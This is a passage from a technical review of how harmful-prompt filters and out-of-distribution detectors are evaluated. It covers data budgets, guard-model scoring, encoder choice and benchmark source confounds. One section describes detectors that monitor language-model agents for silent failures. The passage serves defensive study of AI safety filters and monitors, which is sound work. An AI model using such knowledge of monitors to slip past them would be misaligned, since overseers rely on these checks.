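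If a detector uses a single mean and covariance matrix, sampling equally from each domain shifts the mean toward rare domains and can make common prompts look less typical. Weighting the examples by their domain's share of traffic corrects for this. Sampling by domain also can't ensure coverage of a domain that nobody has listed, and it helps little at 40,000 prompts, where a random sample already contains about 40 examples of something that makes up 0.1% of traffic. The safe test prompts need to keep their natural proportions for the measured false-alarm rate to match the service's.

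### Image detectors with a tenth of the data

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) showed in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that the amount of training data can reverse a ranking of detectors. Their ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired these with seven OOD datasets and dropped pairs whose classes were the same or overlapped heavily, which left 16 pairs. None of the detectors in the main comparison used OOD data for tuning.

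One of the detectors was ODIN, a version of the softmax score that divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant, here 1,000, before turning them into probabilities. Tajwar and colleagues also proposed a distance method called POD. It computes the average squared distance from a new image to 20 stored images of each class and keeps the smallest, so it needs no covariance matrix. The table shows the number of pairs, out of 16, on which one method had a higher AUROC than another.

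| Comparison | Pairs won with all training data | Pairs won with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis against ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD against ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis against plain softmax | 14 | 7 |
| POD against plain softmax | 13 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis against POD | 12 | 6 |

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis detector's decline to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix. But 10% of either CIFAR dataset is 5,000 images, fifty times the smaller reference set in the opening case. The classifier was a ResNet-34, whose final layers normally produce 512 features, so 5,000 images should be enough for an invertible matrix.

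They also retrained the classifier on the smaller dataset, for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200, so the features that all the detectors use changed along with the covariance estimate. This could have mattered a lot, because POD's record against ODIN also fell from 12 wins to 3, even though POD used 20 stored images per class in both conditions. The covariance matrix can't explain POD's reversal, so it may not be the main reason for Mahalanobis's identical reversal against ODIN. It could still explain some of Mahalanobis's losses, because POD kept its lead over plain softmax but Mahalanobis did not.

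Counting wins also treats a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1. The reversal did not depend entirely on the fixed settings, though. When Tajwar and colleagues tuned the settings of Mahalanobis and ODIN on OOD images, Mahalanobis still fell from 11 wins out of 16 with all the data to 6 with a tenth of it.

Later results separate the classifier's training from the size of the reference set. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from a pretrained vision model and used 2, 4, 8, 16 or all available images per ImageNet class. In one condition they retrained the whole model on those images. In another they froze it and trained only a final classification layer, which leaves the vectors used by the nearest-neighbour detector unchanged. The table also includes the energy score, which combines a classifier's raw outputs ℓ_c as S(x) = −log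 Σ_c exp(ℓ_c). All values are AUROCs averaged over four OOD datasets.

| Images per class | Energy score, whole model retrained | Nearest neighbour, whole model retrained | Nearest neighbour, model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.859 |
| 4 | 0.789 | 0.831 | 0.872 |
| 8 | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| 16 | 0.868 | 0.877 | 0.866 |
| All | 0.911 | 0.904 | 0.854 |

The nearest-neighbour AUROC rose from 0.760 to 0.904 when the whole model was retrained. With the model frozen, the AUROC stayed between 0.854 and 0.872, even though the reference set grew from 2,000 images to more than a million. Nearly all the improvement in the retrained version therefore came from better features, not from having more images to compare with.

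The OOD images in this test mostly differ from ImageNet in visible style as well as content, so they are probably far enough from the ImageNet images for a detector to catch them with a sparse reference set. The result may not carry over to harmful prompts that closely resemble safe ones. It still suggests that a team using a fixed public encoder should not expect more data to bring the steep gains that researchers see when they retrain a classifier at every data size.

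### T3 with 500 and 1,000 prompts

Ganguly and colleagues write that 500 safe prompts are enough for the version of T3 with a one-class SVM to reach a "high AUROC" and a much lower FPR@95 on "most benchmarks". In the caption of the accompanying figure, they write that AUROC converges to about 0.90 with as few as 1,000 safe prompts. They don't name the benchmarks in the text or the caption, and they give no AUROC for 500 prompts in the text.

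Whether an AUROC of 0.90 is close to T3's best depends on which benchmarks the figure covers. The claims appear in a discussion of OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals, where the SVM version reached 0.934 after fitting on 3,500 prompts, so 0.90 would be a modest drop. But the same version averaged 0.979 on the six toxicity benchmarks with the main reference set. An AUROC of 0.90 there would mean ordering 10% of safe-harmful pairs wrongly instead of 2.1%, nearly five times as many. Neither claim covers a reference set of 100 prompts, which T3 would have to split into two halves of 50 before computing its measures.

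T3 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests rephrased as innocent-looking study questions after fitting on a fairly small set of 1,250 prompts from Dolly. The test used only 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, and the safe prompts also came from Dolly, so it shows that a narrow reference set can work for equally narrow traffic.

The FPR@95 of 4.35% reported for that test is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged. No whole number of prompts out of 250 safe ones gives 4.35%, but 2 out of 46 attacks does. The figure is probably the share of attacks that T3 missed at a threshold accepting 95% of safe prompts. The OR-Bench result of 22.17% for the version with a Gaussian mixture also matches a share of harmful prompts (133 of 600) and no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The claim that 500 prompts reduce FPR@95 may therefore be about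 missed attacks rather than false alarms.

### Agent monitors with 3 to 50 trusted runs

The smallest reference sets come from the monitoring of AI agents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for runs in which a language-model agent serving simulated airline and retail customers failed without any error message. Their detector compares each step of a run with the steps of trusted runs, which are runs known to have succeeded. For a step with internal vector h of d numbers, the score is

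z = ‖ (h − μ) / σ ‖ / √d

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each number over the trusted steps. A run's score is the highest z among its steps. A second detector measures how far the run's text is from the average text of trusted runs, using a small text encoder.

The main sweep used 165 runs, 21 of which succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif picked a random subset of the successes as the reference set, measured AUROC, and averaged the results over 50 draws at each size. When the reference set shrank from all 21 successes to three, the AUROC of the detector using internal vectors fell from 0.842 to 0.803, and that of the text detector fell from 0.857 to 0.776. On arithmetic problems, where another model had 63 successful runs, the internal detector's AUROC rose from 0.678 with three reference runs to 0.702 with 50, and most of the gain came by about ten.

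Part of this stability is predictable from the formula, because the detector estimates no covariance matrix and each run usually supplies several steps. But the sweep has a serious weakness, because the AUROC of 0.842 comes from scoring the 21 successes against a reference set that contains them. When Naagarajan and Streif removed each successful run from the reference set before scoring it, the AUROC fell by 0.061 to 0.781, a larger drop than the whole decline from 21 runs to three.

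The shape of the curve is also unreliable, because the advantage from scoring familiar runs gets smaller as the reference set shrinks. At 21 runs every success is in the reference set, while at three runs 18 of them are outside it. The retail results show how large this advantage can be. There were only five successful retail runs, and the sweep gives an AUROC of 0.715 when all five form the reference set. Held-out scoring of the same 115 retail runs gives 0.473, slightly worse than chance. Five successes are too few to give a precise estimate or to support the claim that five trusted runs are enough.

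A flat curve can also mean that the reference set contributes little to the score. When Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to the supposedly trusted set until 30% of it was failed runs, the internal detector's AUROC went from 0.842 to 0.849. They explain that most steps in a failed run look normal, so the mean and standard deviation barely change. If so, almost any collection of the agent's steps would work as a reference set, and this detector's tolerance for small sets is little evidence that a detector that has to learn many separate kinds of safe prompt would tolerate them too.

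### A guard model trained on 500 examples

For guard models, the number of training examples takes the place of the reference set's size. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write out its reasoning before classifying a text as harmful or safe. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged. F1 measures performance at one decision rule, so it isn't comparable with AUROC.

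The model trained on 500 examples averaged an F1 of 0.828 across the safety benchmarks, and the one trained on the full dataset averaged 0.841. Sreedhar and colleagues describe the 500-example model as within 3% of full training. The untuned Llama model already scored 0.774, so training on 500 examples added 0.054. Each example also came with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, wrote after seeing the correct label, and the researchers filtered the results. The examples included labelled harmful texts.

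The result also depended on training length. The 500-example model was trained for 50 passes through its data instead of the standard five. In a separate comparison with the same number of passes at every size, four random sets of 500 examples gave an average F1 of 0.746, below the untuned model's score. The average was 0.780 for 1,000 examples, 0.828 for 2,500 and 0.840 for 5,000.

The number of training updates probably explains much of this difference. The model updated its weights after every 32 examples, so five passes through 500 examples give about 78 updates, while 50 passes give about 781, the same as five passes through 5,000 examples. With the number of updates matched, ten times as much data raised F1 only from 0.828 to 0.840. F1 rises much more steeply when the number of passes is fixed, because more data then also means more updates. A developer with 500 examples should therefore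 try training longer before collecting more.

### Where two learning curves cross

A learning curve plots a detector's performance against the amount of data it uses. If one detector's curve lies above another's over the whole range a team might use, the team can choose that detector before deciding how much data to use. If the curves cross within that range, which detector is better depends on the amount of data.

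Both cases occur in the results of Dong and colleagues. With two images per class, the nearest-neighbour detector on the frozen model got 0.859, compared with 0.691 for the energy score on the fully retrained model. With all the images, the energy score was ahead, at 0.911 compared with 0.854. The two were nearly equal at 8 and 16 images per class, so they cross somewhere around there, and small differences in that range are weak grounds for choosing either one. When Dong and colleagues froze the model and trained only the final layer, the energy score reached 0.876 with two images per class and 0.917 with all of them. That version beat both of the others at both ends of the range, so a team able to use it would not need to know where the other two cross.

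The horizontal axis has to match the team's decision. A team that will keep its encoder and collect more safe prompts needs a curve on which only the reference set grows. The results of Tajwar and colleagues don't isolate the effect of reference set size, because the classifier's training changed too. The horizontal axis should also be logarithmic, since going from 100 prompts to 200 can matter as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000. The safe inputs used to compute each point should come from outside the reference set. Different random sets of 100 prompts can give different results, so a single measurement at that size doesn't locate the curve precisely.

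In the opening case, each team tested its own method with only one amount of data, 100 prompts for one and 40,000 for the other. Suppose the AUROCs are 0.90 and 0.92. The method tested with 100 prompts might stay at 0.90 however much data it gets, or it might rise to 0.96 with 40,000. The other method might drop to 0.70 with 100 prompts, or it might hardly drop at all. Both published numbers fit all of these possibilities, so a team with 100 prompts, or one with 40,000, can't tell from them which method to use.

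## Setting up a comparison at matched budgets

Someone comparing a detector trained on 100 prompts with one trained on 40,000 may want to know which algorithm is better at a given data budget, which trained detector works better as supplied, or how much data each method needs to reach a performance target. These questions need different experiments, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

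### Algorithm, product or data requirement

The question about algorithms matters to researchers choosing an idea to develop and to teams with a fixed number of safe prompts. Answering it requires running both methods on the same data, because with unequal budgets a difference in AUROC could come from the algorithm, the data or both.

There is a partial exception when the detector trained on less data scores higher. Suppose the 100-prompt detector outscores the 40,000-prompt one. If more data never made either method worse, the first method would be better at every budget in between, because more data could not lower its score and less data could not raise the other's. But more data sometimes does make a detector slightly worse, as it did for the nearest-neighbour detector on a frozen model in the results of Dong and colleagues, so the lead must be clear. The rest of the two data budgets,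 such as labelled harmful examples, must also match.

The question about products matters to a hospital that has to choose a filter next month. The hospital can't retrain a commercial guard model, and the number of labelled texts the developer collected doesn't matter to its choice. An unequal comparison is right here if it counts everything the hospital must supply, including reference prompts, threshold data and computing time. For finished replies in batches of eight, Ganguly and colleagues measured 69 milliseconds for T3, 41 for a small guard model called DuoGuard and 677 for Llama Guard. A hospital might accept a slightly lower AUROC for a faster filter.

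Such a result shows only how the products rank. Ganguly and colleagues go further, writing that T3's lead over guard models demonstrates that modelling safe text is better than listing harms. But the systems they compare also differ in training data, model size and output format, any of which could account for part of the lead.

Advocates of small-data methods reasonably object to matching budgets, because giving both methods 40,000 prompts would hide the advantage of a method designed to work with 100. But that advantage exists only if the other method does worse with 100 prompts, which nobody can know without trying it. T3 may not need 40,000 prompts either, since Ganguly and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.90 with 1,000. Testing the claim requires measuring how much data each method needs to reach the same target, which takes several budgets per method.

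### Running every method on a grid of budgets

One experiment can answer the questions about algorithms and data requirements.

1. Fix the budgets in advance, for example 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 40,000 safe prompts. Count labelled harmful prompts separately. A fair opponent for kNNGuard, with its 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples, is another method that gets the same 100 labelled examples, such as a linear classifier on the same vectors. Fitting T3 on 100 safe prompts would match only the total.
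2. Draw nested subsets. Shuffle the 40,000 prompts once, then use the first 100, the first 1,000 and so on, with the same subsets for every method. Each step up adds prompts without replacing any, so less of the change in AUROC comes from chance differences between the sets. One shuffle still gives only one set of 100, so the whole procedure needs repeating with new shuffles.
3. Run every method at every size it permits, and record where it can't run. In the set-up of Ganguly and colleagues, a method called ViM relies on a 512-dimensional subspace, but 100 prompts supply at most 99 dimensions. Another, NNGuide, looks at the 100 nearest reference prompts, which in a set of 100 would be all of them.
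4. Keep the encoder and the test data fixed. No test prompt should also appear among the 40,000. For a method like T3 that uses the test batch, fix the size and mixture of the batches too.
5. Write down the tuning rules before the first run, including which settings may vary, how many values to try and which data to choose them on. Safe prompts used for this purpose come out of the budget, so a method that has 100 prompts and needs 20 for validation is fitted on 80.

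The grid takes less compute than it may seem to, because with a public encoder each prompt needs to be encoded only once. The stored vectors can be reused for every subset and every detector that reads them.

The results in the table are invented. They match one version of the opening case, in which the published figures are 0.90 with 100 prompts and 0.92 with 40,000.

| | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
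|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Method B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

A is the better algorithm with 100 or 1,000 prompts, the two are level at 10,000, and B is slightly better at 40,000. If the products are A trained on 100 prompts and B trained on 40,000, B is the better product. To reach an AUROC of 0.90, A needs 100 prompts or fewer, while B needs about 3,200 if its AUROC rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts between 1,000 and 10,000. Which detector needs less data depends on the target, since B reaches 0.92 with 40,000 prompts and A doesn't reach it.

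### Guard models that nobody outside can retrain

Some guard models cannot be placed on this grid because the developer offers only an online service or releases the model without its training data. The best option is then to draw the model's AUROC as a horizontal line across all the budgets and list whatever is public about its training. A detector's learning curve crosses this line at the number of prompts a team would need to match the model's AUROC.

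Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, would make a demanding line of this kind. In the T3 paper, its AUROC on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, is 0.971, compared with 0.968 for T3 with a one-class SVM. T3 does better on the other five toxicity benchmarks.

A horizontal line doesn't show whether labelled training beats modelling safe text at the same budget. To test this, a researcher can train a stand-in for the guard model, such as a small classifier on the same encoder's vectors, with labelled safe and harmful prompts at each budget. If the guard model's underlying language model is public, the researcher can instead fine-tune that model at each size. The number of weight updates should then be the same at every size, because Sreedhar and colleagues found that it mattered more than the number of examples.

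### Scoring a model that answers yes or no

A careful researcher can still handicap a baseline without meaning to, and the easiest way is to throw away its scores. Suppose a guard model outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". It flags a share TPR of harmful prompts and a share FPR of safe ones. Give flagged prompts a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. In a random pair, the harmful prompt scores higher with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The two tie if the model flags both or neither, and ties count as half. So

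AUROC = TPR(1 − FPR) + ½[TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR)(1 − FPR)] = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

A model that catches 94% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of safe ones gets 0.965. Its FPR@95, however, is 1.0. The only thresholds available are to flag what the model flags, to flag everything or to flag nothing, and only flagging everything catches at least 95%. If the same model caught 95% with the same false alarms, its FPR@95 would be 0.01. (Flagging a random sixth of the prompts that the model passes would also bring the 94% up to 95%, with 17.5% false alarms, but FPR@95 normally leaves out such mixtures.)

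Most guard models built on language models can do better than this, because they compute a raw number for each possible next word before they answer. If ℓ_safe and ℓ_unsafe are the raw numbers, or logits, for the two answers, a continuous score is

S(x) = exp(ℓ_unsafe) / [exp(ℓ_safe) + exp(ℓ_unsafe)]

Ganguly and colleagues scored Llama Guard 3-1B in both ways. In the first, they gave every "safe" answer a fixed score of 0.9 and every "unsafe" answer 0.1, or 0.05 if the model named a category of harm. In the second, they used the logits. The table compares the results with T3's. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing attacks on language models.

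| | Llama Guard AUROC, fixed values | Llama Guard AUROC, logits | T3 (SVM) AUROC | Llama Guard FPR@95, fixed values | Llama Guard FPR@95, logits | T3 (SVM) FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.571 | 0.739 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.821 | 0.172 |
| Mean of six toxicity benchmarks | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.104 |
| HarmBench | 0.886 | 0.889 | 0.810 | 1.000 | 0.360 | 0.585 |

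Scoring Llama Guard by its logits closes half of its AUROC gap to T3 on the toxicity benchmarks, but T3 keeps a large lead. On HarmBench, it reverses their order by FPR@95. Ganguly and colleagues call PolyGuard, another guard model, the strongest baseline on the attack benchmarks, but its FPR@95 on HarmBench is 0.645, well above the rescored Llama Guard's 0.360. The HarmBench values are all multiples of 0.005, as shares of 200 attacks would be, so they probably give the share of attacks missed when 95% of safe prompts pass. Under that convention, a yes-or-no model gets 1.0 whenever it passes fewer than 95% of safe prompts.

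WildGuard and Llama Guard 4-12B also have an FPR@95 of exactly 1.0 on all six toxicity benchmarks, and the paper doesn't include a version of either with logits. These values show little about how well the models could separate safe from harmful text.

The same problem can also make a guard model look too good. Llama Guard 3-1B has a published FPR@95 of 14.8% on OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusals. This is the lowest figure in the table, and Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to this dataset, because its results elsewhere are much weaker. But the other three measures in the table (AUROC, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve) all fit a single set of counts, in which the model passed 1,394 of 1,500 safe prompts (92.9%) and 89 of 600 harmful ones (14.8%). The published 14.8% is the share of harmful prompts missed at the model's only real threshold.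 The model caught the other 85.2%. Since neither 92.9% nor 85.2% reaches 95%, a strict calculation would give an FPR@95 of 100% whichever class is positive.

Coarse scores cause a milder version of the problem. MD-Judge rates severity from 1 to 5, so many prompts tie. PolyGuard normally judges a prompt together with a reply. Ganguly and colleagues paired every prompt with the same invented refusal, then converted PolyGuard's verdicts into a few fixed scores. A fair comparison would use a continuous score from each model that has one. For the others, it would report the two error rates at the model's own threshold instead of FPR@95.

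### Giving the baselines the same encoder

T3 embeds each prompt with three encoders. In the main toxicity tests, the nine OOD methods that Ganguly and colleagues adapted as baselines use only one, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. T3's lead could therefore come from its neighbourhood measures, the two extra encoders or both. Running T3 with the Qwen encoder alone would help separate these effects, as would giving each baseline all three encoders and averaging its scores after putting them on a common scale. The main tables include neither comparison.

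Ganguly and colleagues also tested larger encoders, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to check that the 0.6-billion-parameter encoder had not limited the baselines' performance. The table gives mean AUROCs over the six toxicity benchmarks for T3 and two of the stronger adapted baselines. CIDER, as adapted here, searches for nearest neighbours, and the other baseline fits a Gaussian mixture directly to the vectors.

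| | Main experiment | 4-billion encoder | 8-billion encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 (SVM) | 0.979 | 0.902 | 0.922 |
| CIDER | 0.748 | 0.727 | 0.755 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.665 | 0.711 | 0.736 |

T3 stays well ahead, which is evidence that the size of the baselines' encoder doesn't explain its lead. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the lead comes from T3's method rather than the choice of encoder. But the encoders still matter a good deal to T3's results, which worsened when the encoder changed. Its mean FPR@95 roughly tripled, from 0.104 to 0.340 with the 4-billion-parameter encoder and 0.311 with the 8-billion-parameter one. The paper doesn't explain the change or state whether T3 used the larger encoder alone. If it did, the worse results may show how much T3 gains from combining three encoders.

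Several of the adapted baselines, including ReAct, OpenMax and ViM, were also at a disadvantage because they were designed for image classifiers. They need a classifier's raw outputs or weights, which a text encoder doesn't have. Ganguly and colleagues supplied these by training a logistic regression to separate safe prompts from "synthetic background data". Methods designed for many meaningful classes therefore had only two, one of them artificial.

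Some of the results look more like failed adaptations than weak methods. On a hate-speech benchmark by Davidson and colleagues, AdaScale's AUROC is 0.106, so it ordered 89% of the pairs wrong. Reversing its scores would give 0.894, almost the same as DuoGuard's 0.895. Researchers can't reverse scores after seeing the test results, because that would use the test labels. But when an AUROC is this far below 0.5, they should check the adaptation, for example on a separate set of harmful prompts, before concluding that the method fails on text.

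The paper addresses part of this concern by testing three methods directly on text vectors. Over the six toxicity benchmarks, the k-nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.808, the Mahalanobis distance 0.662 and the energy score 0.563. Though simpler, the nearest-neighbour distance beat every adapted baseline, but it was still far below T3's 0.979. T3's use of the test batch can't account for most of that gap, because its AUROC stayed at about 0.95 or higher in the ablation without recall and coverage. The number of encoders could still explain the gap. On six collections of attacks, the nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.451, compared with 0.763 for T3 with an SVM.

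Tuning may not have been equal either. Ganguly and colleagues searched over seven Gaussian mixture sizes and five values of ν for T3. They write that they wanted to tune every method for its best performance, but the appendix lists only one setting for each baseline and no search range.

Using one encoder for every method isn't always possible. kNNGuard uses vectors from nine layers of a language model, while T3 uses vectors from sentence encoders. A researcher could run T3's measures on the language model's vectors, and kNNGuard's voting rule on a sentence encoder's, to see which part of each system produces its results. When comparing the methods as products, each should keep the encoder its developers chose.

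### Rankings on 56 backbones

A ranking of detectors that all use the same encoder may hold only for that encoder. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this for image classifiers in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They took 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, such as blending pairs of images or adding small adversarial changes. They ran 21 detectors on each and measured AUROC on eight OOD datasets in four groups, from photographs of similar objects to handwritten digits and artificial test patterns.

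Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The choice of OOD data group accounted for 34% of the variance. The interaction between backbone and detector had the next largest share, 21%. This is the variation that the average quality of each backbone and detector can't predict. Suppose detector P gets 0.90 on one backbone and 0.80 on another, while detector Q gets 0.84 and 0.86. Both average 0.85, but P is better on the first backbone and Q on the second. When they left out the hardest OOD group, on which most detectors do poorly, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

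No detector was consistently near the top. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. SCALE, ASH and ReAct did their best or nearly their best on the original ResNet-50, the backbone researchers usually use to develop and test such methods. These detectors depend on particular patterns in a network's activations, which newer training methods change. Detectors based on distances or broader statistics of the features tended to vary less. GRAM, for example, lost an average of only 1.7 points of AUROC relative to the original backbone.

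The exact percentages depend on which backbones and detectors Krumpl and colleagues included, and nearly all their evidence comes from ResNet-50. Text encoders could behave differently, but the T3 paper contains a small example of the same effect. On the Davidson benchmark, CIDER beats the Gaussian mixture by 0.679 to 0.630 with the 0.6-billion encoder but loses by 0.702 to 0.611 with the 4-billion encoder. A researcher who wants to claim that one detector is generally better should therefore repeat the grid with several encoders chosen in advance.

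### Tuning without OOD data

Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors for each backbone, because the default settings usually come from tests on the original ResNet-50. This removed one source of unfairness but required a validation set with OOD images. They tried 42 combinations of settings for the GEN detector and seven values for ASH, while the plain softmax score had nothing to tune. With a small validation set, trying more settings makes it more likely that the best result is due to chance.

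The choice of tuning data can also change which detector wins. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several detectors on different OOD datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark and found enough variation in FPR@95 to change their ranking. They propose a way to tune with in-distribution data alone:

1. Pick some of the ID classes at random and train a new classifier on the others. To this classifier, the left-out classes are OOD.
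2. Repeat with different left-out classes, and search for the detector settings that best separate left-out from retained classes on average.
3. Repeat for different numbers of left-out classes, and choose among these numbers using fresh samples.
4. Apply the chosen settings to the original classifier, which was trained on all the classes.

Mondal and colleagues compared tuning on left-out classes with tuning on random-noise images and on slightly altered ID images. Left-out classes gave the largest and most consistent gains for detectors with three or seven settings. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, VRA, which has three settings, had an AUROC of 0.862 after tuning on left-out classes and 0.718 after tuning on noise. The choice of tuning data can also matter for a detector with only one setting. On ImageNet, with OOD images of plants, the nearest-neighbour distance had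 an AUROC of 0.860 when the number of neighbours was tuned on left-out classes and 0.638 when it was tuned on noise.

Mondal and colleagues describe their results as generally comparable to those obtained with OpenOOD's own tuning data. Across the near-OOD and far-OOD averages, the differences ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 3.4. The largest loss was on far-OOD data for ImageNet. OpenOOD's tuning images for that benchmark come from one of the test datasets, which may have helped the detectors tuned on them. Still, a three-point difference can reorder a close ranking, so a comparison should use the same tuning procedure for every detector.

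The main drawback is computing time. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 additional classifiers for CIFAR-10, and they warn that the method could require a lot of computation for large language models. The developer of a harmful-prompt detector with a frozen public encoder could avoid this by leaving one domain, such as computer code, out of the reference set, refitting only the detector, and choosing the settings that best separate that domain from the rest.

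This adaptation is untested. Because the left-out prompts are safe, it favors settings that flag unfamiliar safe requests, which a live service should let through. It also becomes unreliable with very small reference sets. If 100 prompts cover 20 domains equally, each left-out domain supplies only five simulated outliers. With so few prompts, it may be better to fix the settings in advance for every method.

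## What a benchmark's AUROC is separating

Even when two detectors have the same budget, encoder and tuning rules, the test can reward the wrong ability. A benchmark for harmful prompts needs both safe and harmful inputs, and researchers often take the two from different collections. The groups then differ in language, length, format or topic as well as in harm. A source confound is a difference of this kind that lets a detector separate the groups without detecting the property of interest.

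It can produce a very high AUROC. Suppose the safe inputs are instructions to a chatbot, with a mean length of 60 words and a standard deviation of 15, and the harmful ones are tweets, with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 8. If both lengths follow bell curves, a rule that gives shorter texts higher scores has an AUROC of

Φ( (60 − 18) / √(15² + 8²) ) = Φ(2.47) = 0.993

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The rule can't tell a hateful tweet from a tweet about lunch. If the safe inputs were harmless tweets of the same typical length, its AUROC would be 0.5.

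Tests that draw their two classes from different sources tend to favour OOD detectors over guard models. An OOD detector fitted on chatbot instructions responds to any text unlike them, including text that is just short or contains hashtags, whereas a guard model should respond mainly to harm.

### Where T3's safe and harmful test prompts come from

In the main tests of T3, Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful examples from each benchmark and the safe ones from a held-out part of their own safe corpus. Only the safe test prompts, therefore, share their sources with T3's reference set. Several of the toxicity benchmarks are made up of tweets or online comments, while the safe corpus contains instructions and conversations with assistants. T3 could score well on the tweets partly by detecting that they are not requests to a chatbot.

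T3 may still be detecting harm. Perspective API's toxicity scores, which don't depend on T3's reference set, average an AUROC of 0.949 on the same six toxicity benchmarks, compared with 0.979 for T3 with an SVM. Toxicity alone is evidently enough to separate most of these texts, but the tests don't measure how much of T3's result comes from toxicity and how much from format.

In the test on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with harm labels, Ganguly and colleagues again used their safe corpus instead of the benchmark's own safe prompts. They also counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled "harmful" or if it was adversarial, meaning written in the style of an attack, even if it asked for nothing harmful. This lowered the AUROC of guard models that correctly let harmless adversarial prompts through and raised the AUROC of detectors that reacted to the odd wording. On the human-labelled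 part of WildGuardMix, T3 with an SVM reached 0.888 and the best guard model, PolyGuard, reached 0.784.

OR-Bench, which tests for excessive refusals, comes closest to a single-source test because its safe and harmful prompts belong to the same benchmark. T3 with an SVM has an AUROC of 0.934 there, compared with 0.931 for the guard model DuoGuard. On the six toxicity benchmarks, the scores are 0.979 and 0.834. The kinds of prompt also differ, so the change can't all be attributed to the source. But T3's lead almost disappeared on OR-Bench even though its reference set included 3,500 safe prompts from that benchmark, which should have helped it.

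### Fourteen languages and the hh-rlhf pairs

T3's AUROC varies little between languages. On RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic text, the SVM version scores from 0.977 in Russian to 0.982 in Portuguese across 14 languages, while DuoGuard scores from 0.825 to 0.993. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a "language-agnostic geometric signature".

Differences between the data sources could produce the same pattern. The safe texts in this experiment all came from OpenAssistant, and the harmful texts in all 14 languages came from RTP-LX. Any trait that RTP-LX texts share across languages and OpenAssistant prompts lack would raise every AUROC by a similar amount. Sentence structure may be one such trait, since RTP-LX grew out of a collection of sentence openings from web pages and many of its texts stop mid-sentence.

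The foreign languages themselves are a less likely explanation. If T3 had reacted mainly to text that wasn't English, it should have done much worse on the English part of RTP-LX, but its AUROC there was 0.980. The experiment lacks a set of harmless texts in each language, in the same format as the toxic ones. Without such a set, a company serving Hindi speakers can't predict how many of their ordinary prompts T3 would flag.

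In the hh-rlhf test, the safe and harmful examples share a source, because the preferred reply to each conversation counted as safe and the rejected one as harmful. Every method, including T3 and the guard models, had an AUROC of about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to toxic language among the preferred replies. A detector fitted on profanities learns that they are typical and can't flag them as unusual. They also report that the preferred and rejected replies had almost the same vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

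This explanation is reasonable, but the labels probably contributed. In some pairs both replies may be harmless or both harmful, and on those even a perfect judge of harm would do no better than chance. The drop from about 0.98 on RTP-LX to 0.5 on hh-rlhf therefore combines at least three changes: toxic text in the reference set, labels that record preference, and a shared source. It shows that T3's high AUROCs don't carry over to every test of safe and harmful text, but not that the language results come from a source confound. To find out, a researcher could relabel the hh-rlhf replies for harm, fit T3 only on harmless ones, and test it on pairs in which exactly one reply is harmful.

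Ganguly and colleagues cite T3's success on harmful requests disguised as study questions as evidence that a clean reference set is what matters. But that test again used data from two sources, and its attacks share a distinctive framing, so it can't separate the effect of clean safe data from the effect of a different source.

### Safe examples alone don't show which way harm lies

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested a simpler detector on better-matched data. It averages the vectors of safe responses and scores a new response by its cosine similarity to that average. If μ_s and μ_u are the mean vectors of safe and unsafe responses, all scaled to length 1 before averaging, the average safe score exceeds the average unsafe score by

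(‖μ_s‖² − μ_u · μ_s) / ‖μ_s‖

which can be negative. Let μ_s be (0.6, 0), so that the score is simply a vector's first coordinate. If μ_u is (0.4, 0.3), safe responses score 0.6 on average and unsafe ones 0.4, as intended. If μ_u is (0.7, 0.2), unsafe responses look safer than safe ones. The safe examples are identical in both cases, so collecting 40,000 of them instead of 100 would not show which case applies. Scoring along μ_s − μ_u instead always puts the averages in the right order, but it requires unsafe examples.

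Kadadekar used three collections of labelled responses. He kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which two responses to the same prompt had opposite labels. A panel of language models labelled the third collection, Aegis 2.0, whose safe and unsafe responses are not matched by prompt. The table gives AUROCs, with ranges over four encoders.

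| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
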